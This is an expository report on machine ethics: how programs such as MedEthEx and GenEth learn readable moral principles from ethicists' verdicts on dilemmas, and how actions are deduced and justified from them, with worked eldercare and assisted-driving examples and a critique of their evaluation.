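# Learning Moral Rules from Cases and Justifying Actions by Deduction from Them

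## What it means to learn a moral rule and reason from it

Machine ethics is a field between computer science and philosophy whose researchers try to build artificial agents that choose acceptably when their choices affect people. Some want the agent to have an explicit moral rule that a person can read. A program learns the rule from dilemmas that people have already judged. The agent then deduces its actions from the rule, and the same deduction can justify an action when somebody asks why the agent took it.

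In the standard example, from eldercare, a robot reminds a patient to take a medication, and the patient, a competent adult, refuses. The robot can accept the refusal, remind the patient again later, or notify a doctor. *Robot Be Good*, an article in Scientific American, describes how Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, gave a version of this problem to a small humanoid robot. Three duties bear on the decision: to see that the patient benefits from the drug, to prevent harm from missing it, and to respect the patient's autonomy, which the robot fails to do if it nags or calls the doctor too soon. No single duty settles the decision. The robot should respond differently to a missed dose of insulin than to a missed vitamin pill, even if the patient refuses both in the same words.

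### From cases to a rule, and from the rule to an action

The Andersons gave a learning program a set of cases in which people had judged one decision to be right, instead of writing down themselves when each duty should take priority. The program returned a general rule that a care robot should challenge a refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. This step from judged cases to a general rule is called induction, and it happens while the designers are still building the software.

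Once the robot has the rule, it reasons in the other direction, from the rule to a particular case. It deduces whether to challenge the refusal from the rule and facts about this patient and this drug, such as a physician's estimate of how much harm a missed dose could do and how soon.

A valid deduction from a correct rule and correct facts always gives a correct verdict, so if a valid deduction gives a wrong verdict, the rule or the facts must be wrong. Induction doesn't guarantee a correct rule, because different rules can fit the same cases. Suppose people have judged just two cases, deciding that the robot should accept a patient's refusal of a vitamin pill but challenge a refusal of an insulin injection. The rule "challenge when a missed dose would do serious harm" fits both verdicts, but so does "challenge when the drug is an injection".

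A learning program can guarantee only that its rules agree with the cases it was trained on. Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, require a learned principle to be true for every pair of actions in which ethicists preferred the first, and false for every pair in which they preferred the second. The principle is learned by inductive logic programming (ILP), a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, recommend ILP for moral problems because judged dilemmas are scarce and ILP can generalise from few examples, and because people can read and correct the resulting rules. Anderson and Anderson, in *GENETH*, call such a principle's verdicts on cases outside the training set provisional. They train only on cases where ethicists agree,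 and think a machine should not decide on its own where there is no agreement.

### Prima facie duties

The idea of several duties, any of which can give way to another, comes from the British philosopher W. D. Ross. In his example from *What Makes Right Acts Right?* (1930), someone has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose but can help the victims of a serious accident only by breaking the promise. Ross thinks the person should help, but that the promise still counts. Keeping it remains a prima facie duty, meaning that it would be the person's actual duty if it did not also have some other morally significant feature, here leaving people in distress. Ross apologised for the phrase because "prima facie", Latin for "at first sight", suggests an appearance that may be illusory, whereas he meant a real feature of the situation.

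Ross listed seven kinds of duty: fidelity (keeping promises and telling the truth), reparation for past wrongs, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement, and non-maleficence. He considered non-maleficence, the duty not to injure others, more binding than the duty to do good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* counts five, because Ross later treated justice and self-improvement as part of the duty to produce as much good as possible.

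Ross used another case about a promise to argue against reducing every duty to that one. Keeping a promise to Edward would produce 100 units of good for him, and breaking it would produce 101 units for James. If only the total mattered, one would have to break the promise. Ross thought that, by common moral judgment, breaking a promise must do much more good than keeping it to be justified, so the duties cannot all be amounts of a single thing.

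Ross thinks we learn the separate duties from particular cases. We see that this promise ought to count, then that one, and eventually grasp that promises as such count, much as a child handling pairs of matches comes to see that two and two make four. But in this way we learn only what the duties are. When they conflict, Ross holds that no principle exists from which we could deduce which one prevails, so a programmer has no rule to implement. We have to study the situation until we form a considered opinion, which is similar to the judgment that a poem with some fine lines and some weak ones is beautiful on the whole.

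John Rawls, the American political philosopher, complained that a view like Ross's is "half a conception", since rational discussion stops where the principles conflict. The Andersons take their duties from Ross and try to learn the missing rule of precedence from people's verdicts. If Ross was right, there is no such rule, and moral particularists, who hold that the same feature can count for an act in one case and against it in another, would doubt even his list of duties. But the Andersons aim for something narrower than a theory of ethics. A medication robot works in one small domain with a handful of duties, and its rule does not have to hold anywhere else.

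### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches

Learning a readable rule is one way to build a moral agent. Researchers usually classify it using the scheme in *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005), which divides the field into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches.

In a top-down approach, people write the rules by hand. The best-known example is fictional: Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics forbid a robot to injure a human being, require it to obey human orders unless that would cause injury, and let it protect itself when doing so doesn't conflict with the other two laws. Asimov showed how this ordering goes wrong in a 1976 story in which bullies order a robot to dismantle itself. It has to comply because obedience outranks self-protection and it cannot resist without hurting them. Real top-down systems behave predictably, and people can inspect how they work. The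 drawback, according to Tolmeijer and colleagues (2020) in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, is that somebody has to translate loose human knowledge into exact rules and may distort it in the process. If the rules are strict, every exception also requires an amendment, until the rule is extremely long.

In a bottom-up approach, the system learns its moral content through training. Delphi, a neural network for moral judgment, learned from 1.7 million human annotations, according to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026). Other bottom-up agents learn by trial and error and are penalised for prohibited actions. Designers don't have to foresee the exceptions, but it is hard to tell what the system has learned. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) asks whether such an agent favours some norms over others when they conflict,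 or whether it could violate one deliberately, and sees no realistic prospect of a solid answer while the system stays opaque.

Hybrid approaches combine the two, but in such different ways that the label is not very informative. Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (2024), class the Andersons' program GenEth as a hybrid in which experts choose the morally relevant features and the program learns from their verdicts how those features trade off. Alcaraz's own agent is a different kind of hybrid, in which a hand-built symbolic reasoner supervises a learner that works by trial and error. Where a rule comes from and what form it takes are separate questions. Asimov's laws are hand-written and readable, whereas Delphi's moral knowledge was learned in training and is spread over the weights of a network. This report concerns agents whose rules are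 both learned and readable.

### Rules, exceptions and arguments

A rule in a logic program has a head, which is the conclusion, and a body, which lists the conditions. The care robot's rule, somewhat simplified, needs two of them:

`challenge ← refuses, harm_if_missed`

`challenge ← refuses, great_benefit_lost`

The arrow means "if" and the comma means "and". Each line is a clause, and the clauses are joined by an implied "or", so meeting all the conditions of either line is enough. If a patient would come to no harm but would forgo a great benefit, only the lower clause is satisfied, and the robot still challenges the refusal. A fact is a rule with no conditions.

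In classical logic, new information never removes a conclusion. Everyday generalisations are different, and the usual illustration, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) also uses, is a bird named Tweety. Birds usually fly, so Tweety flies; then one learns that Tweety is a penguin and takes the conclusion back. "Birds fly" is a defeasible rule, one that holds unless an exception or a stronger rule applies. In the penguin's case the stronger rule is the more specific one. Logic programs can express exceptions with the word "not":

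`accept ← refuses, not harm_if_missed`

Here "not" means the robot may safely assume the condition is false. It accepts the refusal as long as it has no evidence of harm, and stops accepting it when the doctor reports such evidence. Dyoub and colleagues regard moral rules in general as rules of this kind.

New information can defeat a conclusion in two ways, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* credits to the philosopher John Pollock. The patient's refusal of a drug, for example, is a reason to leave the patient alone. The news that a missed dose would cause a seizure rebuts that conclusion by giving a reason for the opposite one. The news that a fever has left the patient confused undercuts it by casting doubt on whether the refusal expresses a choice at all, though this is not a reason to give the drug. A duty that is outweighed, in Ross's sense, differs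 from one that is undercut. Alcaraz and colleagues stress that a reason keeps its force when a weightier one prevails, so a robot that rightly overrides a clear-headed refusal has still infringed the patient's autonomy.

Formal argumentation, a branch of logic for reasoning with conflicting information, allows conclusions to be deduced and later withdrawn. In the version that Liao and colleagues use, an argument is a deduction of a claim from rules and assumptions. The steps are strict, and only the assumptions can be challenged. One argument attacks another when its claim contradicts an assumption the other depends on.

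Their illustration is the Nixon diamond, an old puzzle about the US president Richard Nixon. Quakers are usually pacifists, Republicans usually are not, and Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. One argument starts from the fact that he was a Quaker, assumes that he was a typical one in this respect, and concludes that he was a pacifist. The other starts from the fact that he was a Republican, assumes that he was a typical Republican in this respect, and concludes that he was not a pacifist. Each conclusion contradicts the other argument's assumption, so the two arguments attack each other.

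An extension is a set of arguments that one can accept together. No member may attack another, and the set must defend its members by attacking whatever attacks them. The Quaker argument and the Republican argument each meet these conditions alone, since each attacks its only attacker, but they cannot be accepted together because they attack each other. The empty set also qualifies because it has no members to defend. Logicians call the largest acceptable sets preferred extensions. There are two here, both reasonable but incompatible with each other. The grounded extension, which is the most cautious choice, is the empty set here. A sceptical reasoner accepts only what belongs to every extension and so draws no conclusion about Nixon. A credulous reasoner treats anything that belongs to at least one extension as a permissible conclusion and can then choose between the options on other grounds.

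Suspending judgment about Nixon causes little trouble, but it is a problem for the care robot. Suppose the robot has one defeasible rule for respecting refusals and another for preventing harm, with no ordering between them. Again there are two extensions, one in which it leaves the patient alone and one in which it insists. If it draws no conclusion, the refusal stands, which in practice is the same as deciding to leave the patient alone. A priority between the rules removes the tie. If preventing serious harm outranks respecting a refusal, the attack succeeds in only one direction, and the single remaining extension contains the argument for insisting. Much of the research on learning moral rules is about where such priorities should come from.

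### Justification and explanation

A justification is a derivation showing that an action follows from accepted rules and facts. In terms of arguments, an action is justified if it is the conclusion of an argument in some extension, and more strongly justified if that argument is in every extension. Justification is always relative to the rules, so a flawless derivation from a bad rule justifies the action by that rule but doesn't show that anyone should have adopted the rule.

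An explanation is an account that lets a person understand why the system acted as it did. The same account often both explains and justifies an action, but it can do one without the other. If the robot never reminded the patient because its battery had died, the dead battery explains the omission but doesn't justify it. A complete derivation can justify an action without helping its audience understand it. Liao and colleagues concede that a deductive trace will always be opaque to some people, and suggest that these people may find it easier to understand an account of which argument defeated which.

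Both differ from a rationale made up afterwards. Imagine a robot that picks its action with an opaque network, then passes the result to another program, which searches for a rule and some facts that would yield the same action. The derivation may be valid and the rule a good one, but the derivation doesn't explain the action, because the robot would have acted the same way without it. To avoid this, the Andersons propose in *GENETH* that the system point to the clauses that were instrumental in selecting the action.

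Users' reactions are a poor guide to the difference. Liao and colleagues cite a 1995 study of expert systems, by Ye and Johnson, in which justifications changed people's attitudes to the system more than other kinds of explanation did, but an invented justification can be persuasive too. A better check is to change the rule and watch the behaviour. If we remove the harm clause from the care robot's rule, the robot should no longer challenge a refusal that only this clause covered. If it still does, something other than the clause is producing the action.

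## From judged dilemmas to a principle over duties

The Andersons' first program for ethical decisions, Jeremy, did not learn from cases. It applied the utilitarian arithmetic of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, 2006). The user estimated how much pleasure or displeasure each action would bring to each person, on a scale from 2 to −2, and how likely that was (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). Jeremy multiplied the two numbers, added up the products for each action and recommended the action with the highest total. This was easy to program, but most ethicists reject some of the results, such as that a high enough total can justify killing one person to save five.

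So the Andersons turned to Ross's separate duties, but still scored actions numerically, as Jeremy did. Each action gets one whole number per duty, which combines how strongly the action affects people, how long the effects last, and how many people it affects.

### MedEthEx: four verdicts for eighteen cases

MedEthEx, a later program, advises health workers on a single kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused a treatment the worker recommended. The worker can accept the refusal as final or try again to change the patient's mind.

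Three duties bear on the choice: non-maleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy. They come from *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. The Andersons left the book's fourth duty, justice, for later. A score of −2 means an action seriously violates a duty, and +2 means it satisfies the duty as fully as possible. Trying again always scores −1 on autonomy. Accepting scores +2 if the refusal is fully autonomous and +1 if it is not. A refusal is fully autonomous only if the patient understands the situation sufficiently and is free of outside pressure, such as a lack of money, and of inner constraints, such as pain or an irrational fear.

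Only three things can therefore vary from patient to patient: the harm at stake (none, some or severe), the benefit at stake (none, some or large), and whether the refusal is fully autonomous. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases. Anderson and colleagues trained MedEthEx on four of them, using verdicts from the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist. The last three columns below give the differentials, which are the right action's scores minus the other action's.

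| What the patient refuses, and why | Right action | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of long-standing religious beliefs | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| A drug that would ease some symptoms of a passing virus, because of false rumours that it is unsafe | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
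| Safe surgery to remove a large benign growth from his face, apparently out of depression | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

From these cases MedEthEx learned a principle with four clauses, any of which makes one action preferable to another:

- Δautonomy ≥ 3
- Δnon-maleficence ≥ −1, Δbeneficence ≥ −3 and Δautonomy ≥ −1
- Δnon-maleficence ≥ 1 and Δautonomy ≥ −2
- Δbeneficence ≥ 3 and Δautonomy ≥ −2

For this dilemma, the clauses mean that the worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would allow any harm or forgo a large benefit. Otherwise, the worker should accept the refusal. The principle gives a verdict in all 14 remaining cases.

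Four verdicts can settle 18 cases partly because one of them, the verdict on the religious patient, settles nine. These nine are the cases that involve a fully autonomous refusal. Harm and benefit both count as heavily as they can against accepting the religious patient's refusal, so if accepting it is right, it is also right to accept the refusal of any fully autonomous patient with less to lose.

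The clause about harm has weaker support. The man who refuses chemotherapy stands to suffer some harm and lose some benefit, but the clause MedEthEx learned from his case requires only the harm. A clause requiring both would fit the same four verdicts. MedEthEx learned the simpler one because, as Anderson and colleagues acknowledge, this implementation is biased towards constraining as few duties as possible. They take the finished principle as support for Ross's view that non-maleficence outweighs beneficence, but part of that support comes from the bias rather than the ethicists' verdicts. They also accept that some clauses go beyond the evidence, and plan to revise a clause whenever a new case contradicts it. They compare this to Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which one repeatedly adjusts principles and judgments about cases to fit each other.

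### How GenEth represents a dilemma

In MedEthEx, people had fixed the three duties and their scales before learning started. GenEth, which Anderson and Anderson presented in 2014, starts with no duties. An ethicist names a dilemma and its two possible actions, then enters cases one at a time, each with its verdict. The duties and their scales emerge during this process.

For each case, the ethicist names the relevant features and gives each a whole number, positive for the degree to which an action has the feature and negative for the degree to which it lacks it. For each feature, GenEth infers a duty to maximise it if the better action has it, or to minimise it if the worse action does. The action's score on that duty is the feature's number, with the sign reversed if the duty is to minimise.

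An action is then a list of scores, or vector, with one score per duty. In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, Anderson and Anderson give an example in which a patient refuses a drug and the robot either notifies an overseer or does not. Scored first on minimising harm and then on maximising respect for autonomy, not notifying is (−1, 1) and notifying is (1, −1). If ethicists judge that preventing the harm matters more, the program subtracts the worse action's scores from the better action's and gets (2, −2). This list of differentials is a positive case, which the principle must cover. Subtracting the other way round gives the negative case, (−2, 2), which the principle must exclude.

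Written out in full, a principle for *m* duties and *n* clauses looks like this:

```
p(a₁, a₂)  ←  (Δd₁ ≥ v₁,₁  and … and  Δdₘ ≥ v₁,ₘ)
           or  …
           or  (Δd₁ ≥ vₙ,₁  and … and  Δdₘ ≥ vₙ,ₘ)
```

Here p(a₁, a₂) means that action a₁ is ethically preferable to action a₂, Δd₁ is the differential on the first duty, and each v is a lower bound that the program must find. A bound set to the lowest possible value excludes nothing, so people leave it out when they write the clause.

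This form already contains moral assumptions. Since every bound is a lower bound, improving an action on one duty can never make it less preferable, which a particularist would dispute. A clause also checks each duty separately instead of adding up the scores, because the Andersons hold that no set of fixed weights can capture how duties interact.

### Learning from the driving cases

The Andersons' main worked example concerns whether a car should take control when its driver is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something. It uses five duties, each to maximise a feature, and the vectors list them in this order: preventing collisions, staying in the lane, respecting the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit, and preventing imminent harm to people.

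| Case | Situation | Take control | Leave the driver in control | Better action | Positive case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | (1, −1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) | Leave | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) |
| 2 | The driver weaves in and out of the lane, with nothing ahead | (1, 1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) | Take | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) |
| 3 | The driver speeds to get a passenger to hospital | (0, 0, −1, 1, −1) | (0, 0, 1, −1, 1) | Leave | (0, 0, 2, −2, 2) |
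| 4 | The driver brakes for a hay bale, with another vehicle close behind and no way to change lanes | (−1, 0, −1, 0, 2) | (−2, 0, 1, 0, −2) | Take | (1, 0, −2, 0, 4) |
| 5 | The driver greatly exceeds the speed limit for no apparent reason | (0, 0, −1, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 1, −2, 0) | Take | (0, 0, −2, 4, 0) |
| 6 | The driver is about to hit a person and has not begun to brake | (0, 0, −1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0, −1) | Take | (0, 0, −2, 0, 2) |

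When the ethicist enters Case 1, only the first three duties exist. The positive case is (0, 0, 2) and the negative case is (0, 0, −2). Every score so far lies between −1 and 1, so every differential lies between −2 and 2. GenEth begins with one clause whose bounds are as low as possible, (−2, −2, −2). This clause admits everything, so it makes each action preferable to the other, which means it treats them as equally good.

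GenEth then raises the bounds until the clause no longer covers the negative case. The two cases differ only on autonomy, and raising that bound by one step, to −1, is enough. The first principle is therefore Δautonomy ≥ −1. This rule is very permissive because an action can satisfy it even if it is slightly worse for the driver's autonomy than the alternative. But GenEth searches for the most general principle that fits the cases, and tightens it when later cases require it.

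In Case 2, ethicists want the car to take over from the weaving driver, which gives (0, 2, −2). The rule doesn't cover this case because the autonomy differential is only −2. It is also permissive enough to cover the negative case, (0, −2, 2), so it recommends leaving the driver in control. GenEth then restarts from (−2, −2, −2), now with two cases to cover and two to exclude.

This time it raises the first clause to (−2, −1, −1). That gets rid of both negative cases, since one fails on autonomy and the other on lane-keeping, but the clause has now lost the positive Case 2 as well. GenEth's remedy for a lost positive case is to add a clause. The new clause also starts from the lowest bounds. A lane-keeping bound of −1 or 0 would still let in the negative of Case 1, where the lane differential is 0, so the bound has to go up to 1. The result is:

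(Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1) or Δlane ≥ 1

Checking it against the two cases and their negatives takes four lines:

| Differentials (collision, lane, autonomy) | Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1 | Δlane ≥ 1 | Does the principle cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: (0, 0, 2) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Negative of Case 1: (0, 0, −2) | No | No | No |
| Case 2: (0, 2, −2) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Negative of Case 2: (0, −2, 2) | No | No | No |

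Case 3, the drive to the hospital, introduces two new features, the speed limit and imminent harm. The principle already covers the case and excludes its negative, so GenEth adds the two corresponding duties to its vocabulary but doesn't use either in a clause.

Case 4 needs larger numbers. Both options with the hay bale involve a collision, one worse than the other, and the danger to the driver is severe, so the scales for collision and harm widen to run from −2 to 2 and their differentials from −4 to 4. The principle from the first three cases gets this one wrong, since it recommends leaving the driver in control. GenEth now needs three clauses:

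- Δlane ≥ 1
- Δlane ≥ −1, Δautonomy ≥ −1 and Δharm prevention ≥ −3
- Δcollision prevention ≥ 1

Suppose the ethicist had stopped there and a car used the four-case principle. In Case 6, a person is in the road and the driver isn't braking. Leaving the driver in control has a lane differential of 0, an autonomy differential of 2 and a harm differential of −2. These values satisfy the middle clause, because −2 is above the bound of −3, and no clause supports taking control. The car would let the driver hit the person, and that decision would follow validly from a principle that agrees with every verdict the ethicists had given. The car would also leave the reckless speeder of Case 5 in control, because none of the three clauses includes speed.

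### When two cases contradict each other

If ethicists give opposite verdicts on two cases with the same scores, no choice of bounds can fit both verdicts, because the principle depends only on the differentials. GenEth detects the contradiction and refers it to the ethicist. Anderson and Anderson reason that if both verdicts are correct, the cases must differ in some morally relevant way that the scores don't capture. They may differ in a feature that nobody has entered yet, or in the degree of an existing feature.

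The medication robot provides an example of each. A patient refuses a drug that would make him slightly more comfortable, and ethicists judge that the robot should not notify the overseer. With the duties in the order harm, benefit, autonomy, the positive case for not notifying is (0, −2, 2). Another patient refuses a drug that would clear up debilitating symptoms, and ethicists judge that the robot should notify. If benefit can only score 1 or −1, the positive case for notifying is (0, 2, −2), the exact negative of the first patient's case, so the principle would have to both cover and exclude (0, 2, −2).

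The ethicist answers that the second drug does much more good, so benefit needs a wider scale. Scoring it from −2 to 2 turns the second patient's case into (0, 4, −2), so a bound on Δbenefit can now separate the two patients. The principle in Anderson and Anderson has a clause with such a bound, Δbenefit ≥ 3.

Widening the scale doesn't resolve the next case, in which a patient due the mildly useful drug doesn't respond to the robot at all. Ethicists want the robot to notify somebody. The benefit and the effect on autonomy are the same as for the first patient, and only the lack of response differs. The ethicist therefore enters a new feature, interaction with the patient, and GenEth infers a duty to maximise it. Notifying somebody satisfies this duty better, which distinguishes this case from the first.

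This is probably the most useful thing GenEth does for ethicists, because it makes them name the difference they were responding to. The same process can show whether two ethicists disagree because they see different features in a case, see the same features to different degrees, or weigh them differently. The risk is that adding a new feature can make almost any pair of verdicts consistent, even if one of them is mistaken. The ethicist can revise a verdict instead, but GenEth cannot determine which repair is right.

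### The principle from all six cases, and a tie

With Cases 5 and 6 added, GenEth produces a principle of five clauses:

1. Δlane ≥ 1
2. Δcollision prevention ≥ 1
3. Δharm prevention ≥ 1
4. Δspeed limit ≥ 1 and Δharm prevention ≥ −1
5. Δlane ≥ −1, Δautonomy ≥ −1, Δspeed limit ≥ −1 and Δharm prevention ≥ −1

The principle covers all six positive cases and none of the negatives. The fourth clause stops the reckless speeder, but its condition on harm keeps it from applying to the driver on the way to hospital. Only the fifth clause protects the driver's autonomy. It leaves the driver in control as long as this is not much worse for lane-keeping, speed or safety. In the Andersons' summary, staying in one's lane is important, the car should avoid collisions and harm to people, and it should prevent speeding unless the driver may be trying to save a life.

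They compared this with other learning methods. A support vector machine, a statistical method that draws a boundary between two classes of examples, can handle complicated data but explains almost nothing. A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of questions, is readable, but the rule they extracted from a tree for the same six cases was less clear and covered fewer cases outside the training set. They count GenEth's wider coverage as an advantage, but it also means that some clauses apply in situations quite unlike the cases they came from.

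Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a child, and the car must decide whether to take control to keep the lane. Taking control scores 1 on lane-keeping, −1 on autonomy and −1 on preventing harm, and leaving the driver in control scores the reverse. In the order of the table, the differentials for taking control are (0, 2, −2, 0, −2). These satisfy the first clause, which requires only a lane differential of at least 1, so taking control is preferable. The differentials for leaving the driver in control are (0, −2, 2, 0, 2). These satisfy the third clause, which requires only a harm differential of at least 1, so leaving the driver in control is also preferable.

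Each action comes out preferable to the other, so they are tied. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, state that tied actions are equally preferable and the system can choose any of them. A car that steered back into the lane and hit the child would therefore comply with the principle. It would still comply if we scored the harm to the child at the maximum, or counted hitting the child as a collision as well, because the first clause depends only on the lane and would still hold.

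The fault comes from the selection of cases. Case 2, the weaving driver, is the only one of the six in which the two actions differ on lane-keeping, and nobody is in danger there, so nothing forced GenEth to put a harm condition in the lane clause. In Case 1 the driver does leave the lane to avoid something, but the Andersons score both actions as leaving it, so the differential is 0. If ethicists judged in a new case that the swerving driver should stay in control, the vector (0, 2, −2, 0, −2) would become a negative case that the lane clause covers, and the program would have to raise a bound. Changing the clause to "Δlane ≥ 1 and Δharm prevention ≥ −1" would exclude that case and still cover the weaving driver.

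Anderson and Anderson caution that a principle drawn from so few cases doesn't cover everything an assisted-driving system might do or every way its behaviours could interact, and they expect more cases to refine it. That is fair, and the principle is easy to repair once somebody has thought of the child. But although GenEth guides the user on which kind of case to enter next, it can only suggest gaps among the features and verdicts it already has, so someone still has to imagine the situation.

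The principle's verdict depends as much on the scores as on the clauses. For example, if a driver is slightly over the speed limit, we could score the actions in two ways, neither obviously wrong. If we score them as the Andersons scored the drive to the hospital, with 1 for taking control and −1 for leaving the driver in control, the speed differential is 2 and the car should take over. If we score taking control as 0, because slowing a car by a few kilometres an hour achieves little, the differential falls to 1. Then the fourth clause supports taking control, the fifth supports leaving the driver in control, and the two actions are tied.

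*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) found this weakness in every system it examined, including GenEth. In the published case studies, the facts come either from very simple mechanisms or from an "oracle", a stand-in that supplies the right values in the right format, and the research concentrates on the reasoning that follows. The Andersons leave questions such as how probable a harm is, or when it would occur, to other parts of the system, which would work out the scores and pass them on. In a real car, working out those scores would be a large part of making a moral decision.

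### The Ethical Turing Test

The Andersons gave five ethicists an Ethical Turing Test to find out whether they agreed with GenEth's principles. Alan Turing had proposed judging a machine's intelligence by whether its answers could pass for a person's. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) traces the ethical version to a 2000 paper by Allen and others. In this version, an ethicist and a program face the same dilemmas. By the Andersons' standard, the program passes if a significant number of its answers match the ethicist's.

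The test had 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains: reminding patients about medication, reconsidering a refused treatment (the MedEthEx dilemma), search and rescue, and assisted driving. GenEth had learned a separate principle for each domain. Seventeen of the questions were cases from the training sets, and 11 were new. The five ethicists gave 140 answers in total, of which 123 (88%) agreed with the system's.

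One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system on all 28 questions. Anderson and Anderson find this reassuring about the new cases, but the ethicist's judgments helped shape the principles, so this agreement is a weak independent check on them. The other four disagreed with the system three, three, four and seven times, so without the ethicist's answers, agreement falls to 95 out of 112, or 85%.

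The Andersons put more weight on how the 17 disagreements were distributed. They fell on 11 dilemmas, and a majority of the five ethicists never went against the system, which the Andersons take to show a consensus on all 28. This conclusion depends heavily on the project's ethicist. With at most two dissenters per dilemma, 17 disagreements over 11 dilemmas mean that six dilemmas had two dissenters and five had one. The project's ethicist never dissented, so the four outside ethicists split evenly on those six. The Andersons themselves hold that a machine should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree, and an even split among four people looks more like disagreement than consensus.

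The most contested domain was the reconsideration of treatment, where their work on learned principles began. They reply that a machine is unlikely to be given such a sensitive decision anyway, and that agreement was clearer in the three domains better suited to autonomous systems. This is a reasonable answer about deployment, but it offers less support for the claim that ethicists' verdicts on that dilemma were settled enough to learn from.

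GenEth is bound to reproduce the verdicts it learned from, so an outside ethicist's agreement on a training case shows only that the original verdict was a common one. Only the 11 new questions test whether a principle extends correctly to other cases, an average of fewer than three for each of the four principles. Assisted driving had two, one about the mildly speeding driver and one about the hay bale again, this time with no vehicle behind.

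The Andersons believe they could improve the result by rewording the questions to make the ethically relevant features stand out more. They are probably right, but if the wording already specifies which features matter, the ethicist can no longer object that GenEth has the wrong ones. That objection is important because, as we have seen, much depends on the features and their scores.

Even so, this is more testing than most such systems get. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that over half of the machine ethics publications they surveyed reported no evaluation or only an informal one. They list GenEth among the minority tested against experts. According to *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), simulated dilemmas are the most popular way to evaluate these systems, and researchers will probably keep using them despite objections because there is no other objective benchmark.

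The main philosophical objection is that agreement with ethicists, however high, doesn't show that a principle is right. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, consider two defences of the Andersons' reliance on experts. The first is that ethicists' intuitions usually conform to valid moral principles. But to check that, we would need to know the valid principles independently, and then we could give those to the machine without consulting ethicists. Kim and colleagues add that experts often disagree, that morally irrelevant details of a situation influence people's intuitions, and that professional ethicists' intuitions don't differ much from everyone else's. The second defence is to also follow Ross in holding that careful reflection lets us perceive moral properties directly. Kim and colleagues find such properties mysterious, and doubt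 that the theory could guide anyone in practice when thoughtful people perceive different things.

The Andersons have a partial answer in reflective equilibrium. People also test the principles that Kim and colleagues would start from, such as respect for autonomy, by asking whether they give acceptable results in particular cases, so judgments about cases are hard to avoid on either approach. This supports using ethicists' verdicts as evidence, but 85% agreement among four outsiders doesn't prove that the principle is correct. For a medication robot, a hospital may need only the more modest claim that the robot's rule matches what most ethicists would say about familiar cases.

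Arnold and Scheutz (2016) argue in *Against the moral Turing test* that matching people's answers is not enough to evaluate an autonomous system, and that designers should make its reasoning explicit and transparent so that others can verify it. GenEth's principles suit that kind of check better than a questionnaire. None of the eight driving questions involved a conflict between keeping the lane and protecting a person, so the ethicists had no chance to notice the tie over the child, which a reader can find quickly by comparing the first and third clauses.

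## Rules with exceptions, learned as logic programs

GenEth's clauses compare two actions by their scores, but people usually state a general moral rule and add exceptions as they come up. For example, a doctor must keep a patient's records confidential unless the patient agrees to share them. Inductive logic programming can also learn rules of this form, including their exceptions, from judged cases without scores.

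### How "unless" works in a program

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis et al., 2024) works through a rule for a nursing-home robot. The robot should open the curtains when a resident asks, unless the resident is undressed, in which case it should leave them closed and say why. But if the undressed resident is highly distressed, the robot should open them anyway.

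The words "in which case" are necessary because "unless" says less than it seems to. "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" tells us that Ana attends if she is not in Rome. It doesn't tell us that she stays away if she is, since she might join remotely. In the same way, "open the curtains unless the resident is undressed" leaves open what to do when the resident is undressed, so the rule has to say so separately. As a logic program, leaving out the spoken message, the whole rule is:

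```
open         ← asked, dressed
open         ← asked, not dressed, distressed
keep_closed  ← asked, not dressed, not distressed
```

The word "not" works as it did in the care robot's rule for accepting refusals. The condition `not dressed` holds as long as the program cannot derive that the resident is dressed. Logicians call this negation as failure.

Answer set programming is a kind of logic programming that uses this "not". A general-purpose program called a solver looks for answer sets, which are sets of statements that the rules and facts support. Suppose the resident has asked and is distressed, and the solver is testing the candidate set {asked, distressed, open}. It assumes that everything outside the set is false. It deletes the third clause, which requires `not distressed`, and drops the condition `not dressed` from the second, because the candidate already satisfies it. The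 second clause now reads `open ← asked, distressed`. The solver then derives exactly the candidate set from the facts and the remaining clauses, so the candidate is an answer set. The set {asked, distressed, keep_closed} fails the test because the clauses still produce `open` and nothing produces `keep_closed`.

Some programs have several answer sets. A program has two if each of two rules applies only when the other's conclusion is absent and no priority between the rules decides which one applies. The Nixon example had two extensions for the same reason.

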